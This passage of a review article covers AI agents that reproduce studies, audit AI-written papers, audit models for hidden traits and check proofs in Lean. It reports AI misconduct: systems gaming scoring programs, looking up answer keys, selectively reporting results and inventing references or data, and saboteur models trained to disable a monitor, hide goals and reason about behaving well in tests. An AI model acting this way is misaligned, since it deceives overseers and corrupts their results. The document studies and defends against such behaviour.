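People also do somewhat worse without the code. In *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce the results of one study on immigration and policy preferences. Teams with the original code got the same sign and the same verdict on statistical significance 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for teams that had only a description. These rates aren't directly comparable with the agents' 85% to 91%, which required only the same sign and covers 48 papers instead of one.

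Kohler and colleagues then had another agent compare the new code with the original code wherever the numbers differed. Most mismatches arose because the paper had left out or contradicted something in the original code, and fewer arose because an agent had misunderstood or ignored the paper's description. An AI judged these causes, so they are less certain than the comparison of numbers. Still, the method gives a specific explanation for a mismatch that a person can check. In the breakfast study, for example, the agent could report that the original code includes the zeros and the new code does not.

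Agents often reach the same conclusion as a paper without getting the same number. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), language models reanalyzed 180 studies and produced usable estimates for 169. Their conclusions agreed with the original in 80% of these, but only 24% of the estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Conclusions are much easier to match because there are only a few possible ones, and a wrong analysis can still reach the right one.

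More detailed descriptions of the methods made no meaningful difference in that study. This is hard to reconcile with Kohler and colleagues' finding that vague papers cause most mismatches. The more detailed descriptions may still have omitted the choices that mattered, such as how to treat absent pupils.

Experts given the same question and data can also get different estimates. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* had 146 research teams estimate the same causal effect. The differences between teams were often about as large as the uncertainty from random sampling. Giving every team the same research design reduced agreement, partly because some teams failed to follow it. Agreement improved when the study also restricted how teams could clean and prepare the data. A gap between an agent's estimate and a published one may therefore be no larger than the gap between two competent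 economists' estimates.

### Materials science and machine learning

Agents do worse when the original work involved long computations with specialized software. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent setups on 85 claims from ten papers that use computer simulations to study materials. The best setup succeeded on 53% of the claims. Agents did worst when they had to work out the procedure from the paper's text alone. They typically left out steps, departed from the published method, or wrote workflows that broke when they ran.

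An AI judge decided which attempts succeeded, using step-by-step solutions written by experts and hidden from the agents. Experts also graded 40 of the attempts on the same five-point scale, and the judge's score was within one point of theirs on 80% of them. An attempt needed four points to count as a success, so a one-point difference could change the verdict, and the 53% figure is therefore approximate.

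*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) measured how much agents depend on what authors release when reproducing machine learning results. The researchers chose one result from each of 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference for agents to reproduce. For example, one paper describes a way of adapting an image-recognition model and reports 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite photographs. An agent succeeds if it runs the experiment and gets close enough to that number.

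Thirty-four papers came with the code, the data and the trained model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four agents overall, reproduced 14 of these (41%). For another 33 papers, the agent had to train the model itself, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 9 (27%). The last 33 papers had no code, and the best agent on these, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15%.

Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so the agents did not fail for lack of computing power. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. A person rebuilding an experiment would usually compare an early result with the paper's and look for the cause of any difference. The agents often made partial progress, though. On papers where it had to train the model, DeepSeek reached at least a partial reproduction 22 times out of 33.

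These figures probably understate what the strongest agents can do, because three of the four models were open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and the test left out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 project in which people did considerably better, reproducing 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code. The comparison is loose because the papers were different and the agents had a fixed limit on computing.

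### What a failed rebuild is worth

A low success rate makes an agent's failures uninformative. Let $p$ be the probability, before the attempt, that the published number really does follow from the described method and data. Let $c$ be the chance that the agent gets the number when it does follow. If the agent never matches a number that doesn't follow, then

$$P(\text{number follows} \mid \text{rebuild fails}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}.$$

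Suppose $p$ is 90%. After a failed rebuild by an agent with $c$ = 15%, the probability is still 88%, but it falls to 64% with $c$ = 80% and to 31% with $c$ = 95%. A journal screening papers would learn almost nothing from the weakest agent's failures, but a failure by the strongest would be a good reason to contact the authors.

The 15% from RECLAIM isn't quite $c$, because some of the papers without code may contain results that nobody could reproduce. Estimating $c$ properly requires papers whose results people have already reproduced, like the 48 that Kohler and colleagues used.

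The formula also assumes that a match is genuine. Salunkhe and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check this by tracing each reported number to the computation that produced it. An agent that copied a number from the paper scored zero. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the AI's grades. Measured against their grades, the AI's "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). If its precision and recall were equal, people would have rejected about 13 of the 73 reproductions it accepted.

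### Training an agent to rebuild experiments

Many agents stop early or skip comparisons, but developers can try to train them to do better. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model, Faraday, for this purpose. Faraday plans the work and directs a much larger model, GPT-5.5, which writes code. Faraday's training tasks come from Replica, a collection of 310 figures from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and must recreate the figure by running the experiment.

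The agent has one-seventh of a high-end graphics processor for an hour. Many of the original experiments needed far more than that, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim. If the smaller version gives a different result, the paper may be wrong, or the effect may appear only at full size.

Scoring such attempts is difficult because a figure can look right even if, for example, the agent drew the expected curve without running anything. So Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a separate scoring guide for each task. A GPT-5.5 judge examines the agent's code, its record of work and the original figure, and can rerun the code. It scores the attempt on how closely the figure matches, whether the result supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether the agent cheated.

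To validate the judge, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had doctorates or were studying for them. Each person compared three or six attempts at the same figure, with access to the code and the original figure, and explained their ranking. The researchers report that the judge agrees with human assessments. Where the judge preferred Faraday's attempts to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the experts did too.

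Faraday outscored both Claude and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. Its average advantage on the unfamiliar tasks was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues also observed that Faraday was more likely to build the mechanism a paper described and less likely to take shortcuts that made its result look good.

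The rankings are good evidence that the judge can pick the better of two attempts, but weaker evidence that it can tell whether an attempt succeeded, since the best of six failures would still rank first. A journal deciding whether to trust a paper needs to know whether the attempt succeeded, so it would need a judge tested on attempts with known outcomes.

### A community of 936 agents

Another 2026 experiment compared AI reviewers that only read studies with reviewers that ran the code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the project, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, posted them to a shared server with code and data, and reviewed one another's work. Most of the studies were experiments on small language models, so other agents could check the results by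 running code.

In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. Its referees normally read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, which sounds respectable, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected drafts openly described the limitation, and the referees could not distinguish a weakness that the author had disclosed from one that the author had hidden. If these rates held generally, a pass from such a referee would multiply the odds that a draft was sound by only

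$$\frac{1 - 10/16}{1 - 11/16} = \frac{6}{5} = 1.2.$$

The referees stopped working when the journal ran out of credit, so the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each. In one study, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the instructions given to a model contained the functions it was supposed to discover. The third study's code replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

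After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that its model had access to some of the test answers. Without those answers, the model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the study.

A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees therefore judged severity better than chance, but an editor who rejected every study with a major criticism and ignored minor criticisms would have discarded many sound studies and missed some fatal problems.

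Running code helped less with deciding what a result meant. Agents that recomputed main findings from the saved output files reproduced every one they tested. Yet of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, and recomputing its numbers will not reveal that. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as evidence that a model's ability to improve itself had collapsed, and another agent could have reproduced the plot without finding the mistake.

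Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the project found agents' research more rigorous than people's but with far fewer new concepts. The finding about rigor is less secure than the one about novelty. It is based on two AI judges that compared 202 agent studies with similar human papers, reading only the text. According to Maier, one laboratory, which used a structured replication process, accounted for the agents' entire overall advantage. In a separate test, all 21 text-only judging setups failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled.

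### Testing a claim on new data

Reproduction cannot show whether a pattern exists outside the original data, and many published patterns do not reappear in new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) compares thirteen methods of deciding whether a replication has succeeded. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the method, with a median of 49.3%. An agent that reports "the claim replicated" should therefore state which method it used, and preferably choose that method before seeing the data.

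Sometimes the new data needed for a replication already exist. Schwartz and colleagues cite a project by Muravyev that used AI to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases. For 1,005 of them, it then estimated the result again using data from after the original study period. Financial markets produce new records every day, so an agent can test an old claim about share prices without collecting data itself, though it still depends on the exchanges and companies that recorded the data.

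Agents can produce new observations themselves when the subject of the research is software. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 more recent models. By September 2026, 22 of the findings had largely disappeared and 17 had weakened. For example, a 2023 study had found that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invented references. Because models change, a failed replication can mean that a finding was true when it was published but has since gone out of date.

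Checking most results about the physical world requires a measurement. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Arai (2026) connected AI agents to an experiment in which they controlled quantum spins in diamond with microwave pulses. The agents' first experiment agreed with a theoretical prediction they had derived, but their repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had drifted during data collection. The agents treated the result as inconclusive, changed the procedure without loosening the standard for success, and ran the experiment again. The second experiment supported the prediction. Without the repeated reference measurements, later analysis of the main data might not have revealed the drift.

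Such experiments are much harder to repeat in medicine. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed solution immediately and at almost no cost, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An agent can rerun a drug trial's statistics in minutes, but repeating the trial means recruiting patients, treating them and waiting to see whether they recover.

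## Auditing the evidence behind a result and the model that produced it

An audit examines how a result was produced, whereas a critic looks only at the result itself. One kind of audit traces each claim in a paper to its evidence, which is often possible even when repeating the work would cost too much. Another examines the AI model that did the work for tendencies that would make its results unreliable.

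### Following a claim back to its evidence

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system from Google Cloud that links the claims in its papers to evidence as it writes. The evidence required depends on the type of claim. A citation needs a real publication that supports it, and a number needs a recorded output, such as a line in a log. A description of a method needs code that implements it. A conclusion, such as "outperforms the baseline by 5%", needs the numbers and methods it rests on.

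The system builds and checks these links in several steps.

1. It takes its references from a scholarly database, and it saves the scores and logs of every experiment.
2. It drafts an outline in which each factual claim carries a tag pointing to a log line, a score file, a reference or another record.
3. An ordinary program confirms that the tagged records exist and that the main score matches the recorded one.
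4. A model looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the system rewrites or drops whatever lacks support.
5. After writing the full text, the system compares every claim with its record again, because rewording can change what a sentence claims.

An auditor follows the links in the other direction. On a problem about minimizing the cost of sending data between cloud data centers, ScientistOne's best solution had a cost of 618.08, compared with 626.24 for a human expert's. To check that comparison, an auditor would find 618.08 in the log and rerun the program that produced it. The auditor would also check whether the code uses the method described in the paper, and look up the expert's figure in the original publication.

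### An audit of 75 AI-written papers

Meng and colleagues audited 15 papers from ScientistOne and 15 from each of four other systems: AI-Researcher, DeepScientist, AI Scientist-v2 and AutoResearchClaw. The papers covered five computing problems, and every system ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The audit had four checks. It reran each paper's code and compared the score with the published one, allowing for random variation. AI judges voted on whether the code broke the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. The audit also looked up every reference in academic databases. Finally, AI judges compared the method described in the paper with the code.

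| System | Scores confirmed | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 (9%) | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 (21%) | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 (2%) | 3 of 15 |

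The score check left out one problem because its scores depend on the computer's speed. AI Scientist-v2's results on rules and methods are hard to compare with the others because its design was poorly suited to these problems.

All five systems used the same model, so the model alone can't explain why one invented a fifth of its references and two invented none. The two that invented none took their references from databases before writing, while DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory.

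Some of the faults would have been very hard to spot in the paper. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a task whose scores run from 0 to 1. The system had calculated a different quantity and presented it as the score. It had measured the baseline the same way, so the paper was internally consistent.

Another AutoResearchClaw paper described a method called STAR, which used a fast approximate formula to estimate costs. The code contained no such formula and ran the full simulation every time. The paper's score of 3,311 was still within about 3% of the score from rerunning the code, so someone who checked only the score could easily have accepted the paper without noticing that the code didn't implement the method it described.

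A number can also be wrong even if it comes from a real log. An AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, which came from a side experiment with different code. The submitted program had scored 22.79. A useful link therefore has to identify the run and code that produced a number, as well as a place where the number appears.

ScientistOne had only one mismatch between method and code, but it was serious. The paper described a search guided by a language model, and the code never called one. Its numbers were more reliable, with 627 of 639 numerical claims matching the log lines cited for them. At most four of the 12 failures were real mismatches. However, the check allowed a difference of 5%, so a paper could report 87% accuracy where the log had 84% and still pass.

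The same team designed ScientistOne and the audit, so the audit tests for the faults that the system was built to avoid. The reference check tested only whether a cited publication exists, not whether it supports the sentence citing it. People verified the faults that the first three checks reported, but nobody measured how many the checks missed.

At least two papers that exploited a weakness in the scoring program passed the check. On a task about arranging tables, the papers by AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne all scrambled the columns in a way that the program did not detect. A majority of the five AI judges flagged only AI-Researcher's paper. Two judges flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, which was too few to fail either paper.

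A majority vote makes such misses more likely. If each judge independently has a 40% chance of noticing a fault, at least three of the five will notice it only 32% of the time, while at least one will notice it 92% of the time. Flagging every paper with at least one vote would also raise more false alarms, but since people reviewed the reported violations anyway, the extra reading would probably have been worth it.

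### Recording links during the work

A link between a claim and its evidence is usually more reliable when the system records it during the work than when someone reconstructs it afterwards. Someone searching afterwards already knows which number they need, and a project with hundreds of runs may well contain it somewhere. A recorded link can also be wrong, since it comes from the same system as the claim, but it commits the system to a particular piece of evidence that an auditor can check.

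Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, compared their own system, XCientist, with three others that keep less complete records. XCientist records where each idea came from, how the design changed and which code produced each result. These records matter because a project can drift from its plan. In one case, XCientist was supposed to add corrections to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but the first version it produced replaced the model altogether, so a score from that version would not measure how well the corrections work.

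In an audit with a fixed budget, an AI tried to link claims to sources, code and experiments. It could not settle 7.2% of the links for XCientist, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% for the other three systems. GPT-6 Astra then searched more widely for evidence on all 198 unsettled links. For the other three systems, it found support for 113 of 172 links and mismatches in 34, and left 25 unsettled. For XCientist, it found support for 22 of 26 links and a mismatch in one.

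Most of the claims with missing evidence were therefore sound, and good records mainly made the claims easier to check. Across both stages, 4 of XCientist's 362 links (1%) were mismatches, compared with 48 of the other systems' 344 (14%). The record-keeping may not explain all of that difference, because the systems made different claims and XCientist also had separate AI agents checking its work at each stage. The verdicts are also somewhat uncertain. When people reviewed 20 of them, they changed six, all to "supported".

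Reviewers can also use records made during the work to find what a paper left out. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how AI research systems choose which of five candidate projects to pursue or report. A system should choose by the results during development and use the final test only to measure the winner. Luo and colleagues rearranged the test scores so that the worst candidate in development had the best test score. AI Scientist-v2 then chose that candidate 49% of the time, but never chose it when the scores were in their normal order. A paper about the winner would look like an honest report of a single experiment, but a reviewer could find the other four candidates in the logs.

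In another experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 30% of the correct answers in a dataset, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 70%. One of AI Scientist-v2's papers reported 100%. The system tended to use only part of the data or invent its own, sometimes without disclosing this in the paper. An AI auditor was again much more accurate with the logs and code than with the papers alone. The logs were most useful for helping the auditor detect selective reporting and poor choices of test, while the code helped it detect faulty implementations.

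Some systems require records before a claim can be published. *ResearchLoop* (2026) keeps a list of claims and admits a performance claim only when the required runs, baselines, measurements and audit records exist. If an experiment contradicts a claim, the claim and the experiment both stay on the list so that an auditor can see the failures too.

### What auditing the model adds

Auditing a paper can reveal that a model invented a reference, while auditing the model might reveal that it tends to invent references when asked about a particular subject. People can use the second finding to anticipate errors in outputs that nobody has seen yet and to decide which past outputs to check again.

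Auditors mostly look for unwanted traits in a model by interviewing it, putting it in simulated situations where it might misbehave, and inspecting the activity inside its network. To measure how well this works, researchers deliberately train such a trait into a model and test whether an auditor who hasn't been told what the trait is can find it.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents that audit models. The first investigates a model freely by talking to it, searching its training data and inspecting its network. In one example, the agent saw signs in the network's activity that a model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to the model. In a harder test, the agent had to find the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret. It succeeded in 13% of attempts and tended to fix on its first idea.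 Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Anthropic had earlier given the same challenge to four human teams, and three found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few for a precise comparison, but the agent was probably worse than a good human team. Even the 42% may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same test while developing the agent.

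The second agent writes tests for a trait that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the trait from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and it found seven of ten implanted traits. People still had to read the many conversations it picked out.

### Petri and a blind test with saboteurs

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates this kind of broad search. One model, the auditor, invents a situation for the target model and plays the other parts in it, such as the user. A third model, the judge, then scores the conversation for misbehavior. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models sabotage AI research. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops the tool, so that its results don't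 depend on an AI company.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's use of Petri on five models. They had trained three to sabotage the company's work and left the other two benign. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI outputs, it switched off the program's detection of bad behavior and said the program was fixed. The audit produced about 2,100 conversations per model. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to read the results, and identified all five correctly.

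The automated reports alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid it. Suppose 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for misbehavior and the rest score 2. The average is 2.08, close to the average of 2 for a model that never does anything terrible. The researcher succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores, and an automated audit could report those separately.

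Deliberately hidden faults are harder to find than accidental ones, and these saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage. The result is good evidence that the audit catches open sabotage, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a model trying to avoid detection.

### How often agents find the trait

AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 unwanted traits. One trait is to write programs that only return the expected test answers when a problem is impossible, and present them as complete solutions. Another is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The models learned their traits from either documents describing the trait or conversations demonstrating it, and they were then trained not to confess.

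The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the trait. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Agent's tools and target models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only, all models | 35.5% |
| Best extra tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

With the best tool, a second model writes many fragments of text and the target continues them outside the usual chat format. A similar tool has the target write the user's side of a conversation. Models that favor Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the models treat people from different companies. The agent found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of these models.

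The hardest models to audit had learned their traits from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. A report that finds no bad trait in such a model is weak evidence that it has none. Suppose one model in ten has a bad trait and the agent never accuses a good model. If the agent catches 58% of bad models, finding nothing lowers the chance of a bad trait from 10% to 4.5%, but if it catches only 22%, the chance falls only to 8%.

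Even those figures don't measure false alarms. Every model in AuditBench has an implanted trait, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would report one in a model without any. An agent also gets ten guesses per attempt, so it can succeed even if nine are wrong. Anyone using the agent on a new model would have to test each guess.

Agents often had useful evidence and failed to use it. When they audited a model that faked its programming solutions, one tool detected internal activity related to the format of competition problems. The agents then asked the model general questions about puzzles and code instead of giving it an impossible problem. The agents ran on Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model, so stronger agents may do better.

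### Looking inside the network

In AuditBench, tools for inspecting the network helped less than the best conversational tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models and slightly lowered it on the harder ones. Part of the problem was the quality of the tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) presents a better way of pushing a model's internal activity toward honest answers. With this method, an agent found the trait in roughly 83% to 91% of attempts, compared with 42% to 44% without it. The test covered only models that had learned their traits from documents, so the method may do worse on others.

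AI agents can also run experiments to describe what a single component of a network does. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) reports on agents from MIT that do this. An agent might give an artificial neuron the words "tree", "happiness" and "car" and see that it responds most strongly to "car". It would then try planes and boats, and might conclude that the neuron responds to road transport. The researchers built the components themselves, so they could compare each description with the correct one.

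The agents failed to describe almost half of the components accurately. They usually found the general pattern but missed irregular details, probably because they had tried too few inputs where the component behaved differently. This is a serious weakness in an auditor, because a harmful trait may appear only in rare situations. Giving the agents relevant inputs at the start helped considerably, but in a real network nobody may know which inputs are relevant.

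*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, a November 2026 paper, found that a little extra training on a small, fixed set of examples can reveal a hidden trait without the auditor knowing or searching for the situation that triggers it. This newer method worked in controlled settings, but its developers have not yet compared it with other ways of auditing.

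### Models that recognize a test

The main objection to testing a model's behavior is that the model may behave well only because it recognizes the test. One of the models that Treutlein and colleagues trained to be saboteurs came close to demonstrating this. When someone pressed it to release another AI model without permission, it considered in its private reasoning whether the request was a test, noted that refusing might earn it trust for later sabotage, and then refused. Anthropic would want a model to refuse, so the motive was visible only in the reasoning.

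This objection weakens evidence of good behavior much more than evidence of bad behavior. A model that sabotages a simulated company has still shown that it will sabotage something, but a model's good behavior in a test it recognizes is poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

One response is to make the tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by showing a model a Petri conversation beside a real one and asking which was real. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the Petri conversation half the time. The model chose it only 4.6% of the time at first, and 32.8% once the auditor had real instructions, tools and code to work with. How often models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. That is mildly reassuring, although the models could still usually recognize the audits.

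*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) goes further by running the target inside software that people use, such as Claude Code. The auditor also revises its messages after the target criticizes their realism. In tests of these revisions, two Claude models behaved slightly worse and GPT-5.5 slightly better, so greater realism does not always expose more misbehavior. Both techniques made audits harder to distinguish from real conversations, but the target still identified the real one more than half the time. We can't tell from the target's comments how often it recognizes a test, since it may do so without mentioning it.

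## Translating a proof into a language that a computer can check

A formal proof is a mathematical argument in steps so small that a computer can check each one against the rules of logic. If every step passes, the proof is valid, even if the AI that wrote it was guessing or trying to deceive. Auditors who test a model, by contrast, have to allow for the possibility that it is hiding something.

### How Lean checks a proof

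Several programs can check formal proofs, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls Lean the most popular among mathematicians. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces it with a tiny theorem:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement to be proved, that 2 equals 2, comes after the colon, and the proof goes after "by". So far the proof is only "sorry", a placeholder that lets a programmer leave the proof for later. Replacing "sorry" with "rfl", which tells Lean that the two sides are the same by definition, completes the proof. If the statement were 2 = 3, "rfl" would produce an error.

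Proofs of serious theorems also use earlier theorems and automatic search. Lean converts the resulting proof into elementary steps, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules. Even if the code that searches for proofs is full of mistakes, those mistakes can't make Lean accept a false theorem, because Lean accepts a proof only if it passes the kernel's check.

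People therefore don't have to trust an AI that writes a proof, but they still have to trust the statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms and the kernel. If a project defined "prime" so that 9 counted as prime, a valid proof about primes would be about the wrong numbers. A project can also add its own axioms, and an axiom that assumes the theorem makes the proof trivial.

Many definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that experts check carefully. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A project that uses only Mathlib's definitions leaves much less for a reader to check.

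People used to do the translation by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. An attempt by Meta to formalize 26 textbooks, published as recently as May, was full of errors.

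### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean definition called "FermatsLastTheorem" that looks like the same statement. It requires $a^n + b^n$ to differ from $c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n$ at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still compiles the definition, because a false statement can be grammatical, but it would reject any attempted proof.

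A false statement is therefore a fairly safe mistake, since people can tell that something is wrong when the proof is missing. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem requires $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be positive but writes that for every $n \geq 3$ there exist such numbers with $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. Setting all three to 1 proves this in one line, because 1 + 1 is not 1. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and the theorem could still be named "FermatsLastTheorem" in the file.

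### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before believing that Lean has verified a paper's theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four, which amount to the following.

1. Does the Lean statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

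Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13 million lines, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also runs AI-written code only in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because Lean is a full programming language and a malicious file could delete a user's data.

Code can compile without proving the theorem. It may contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or an extra axiom, or it may prove a different statement under the same name. Lean's Comparator tool guards against this by comparing two files. One contains the statement that people have read, with "sorry" as its proof, and the other contains the AI's proof. Comparator checks that the AI has proved that same statement using only permitted axioms. A user can also check the proof with a second, independently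 written kernel, in case the first has a bug.

A computer can do almost all of this. Comparing the Lean statement with the paper's usually takes someone who can read both.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on October 6, 2026 solve or make progress on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI listed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Figures for how much of this work Lean has checked differ partly because they count different things.

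| What is counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with some Lean code | 722 papers | about 45% |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | 372 problems | 42% |
| Theorems whose Lean code omits the paper's main theorem | 290 theorems with Lean code | about 13% |

The bottom row comes from Buzzard, who found about 38 such theorems. One of the papers proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive. OpenAI had never said the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published while some of the formalizations were unfinished.

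OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code.

This is very weak evidence that Lean helped. All three withdrawals came from a single error, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have been in one without it. A better argument for Lean is that a wrong sign in a formal proof produces a step that the kernel rejects. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level.

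Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still hadn't been through all four of his tests, though he had no reason to expect failures.

Some statements are much harder to compare than others. One of the OpenAI papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so an expert can read it in minutes. By contrast, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, not counting any proof.

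### The classification of finite simple groups

In autumn 2026 the company Axiom Math used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that no one person had fully understood it. Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

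Buzzard points out that the Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of important definitions, spread across more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library. They include definitions of most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib lacks. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

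A proof of the classification of finite simple groups would be evidence that the sporadic groups were defined correctly. If a definition accidentally described some other group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a proof would not reveal a definition that was too broad. Allowing extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

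Independent experts told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with Axiom's formalizations. Neither this theorem nor Fermat's was seriously in doubt. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value, because correctness was not the main thing mathematicians wanted from it.

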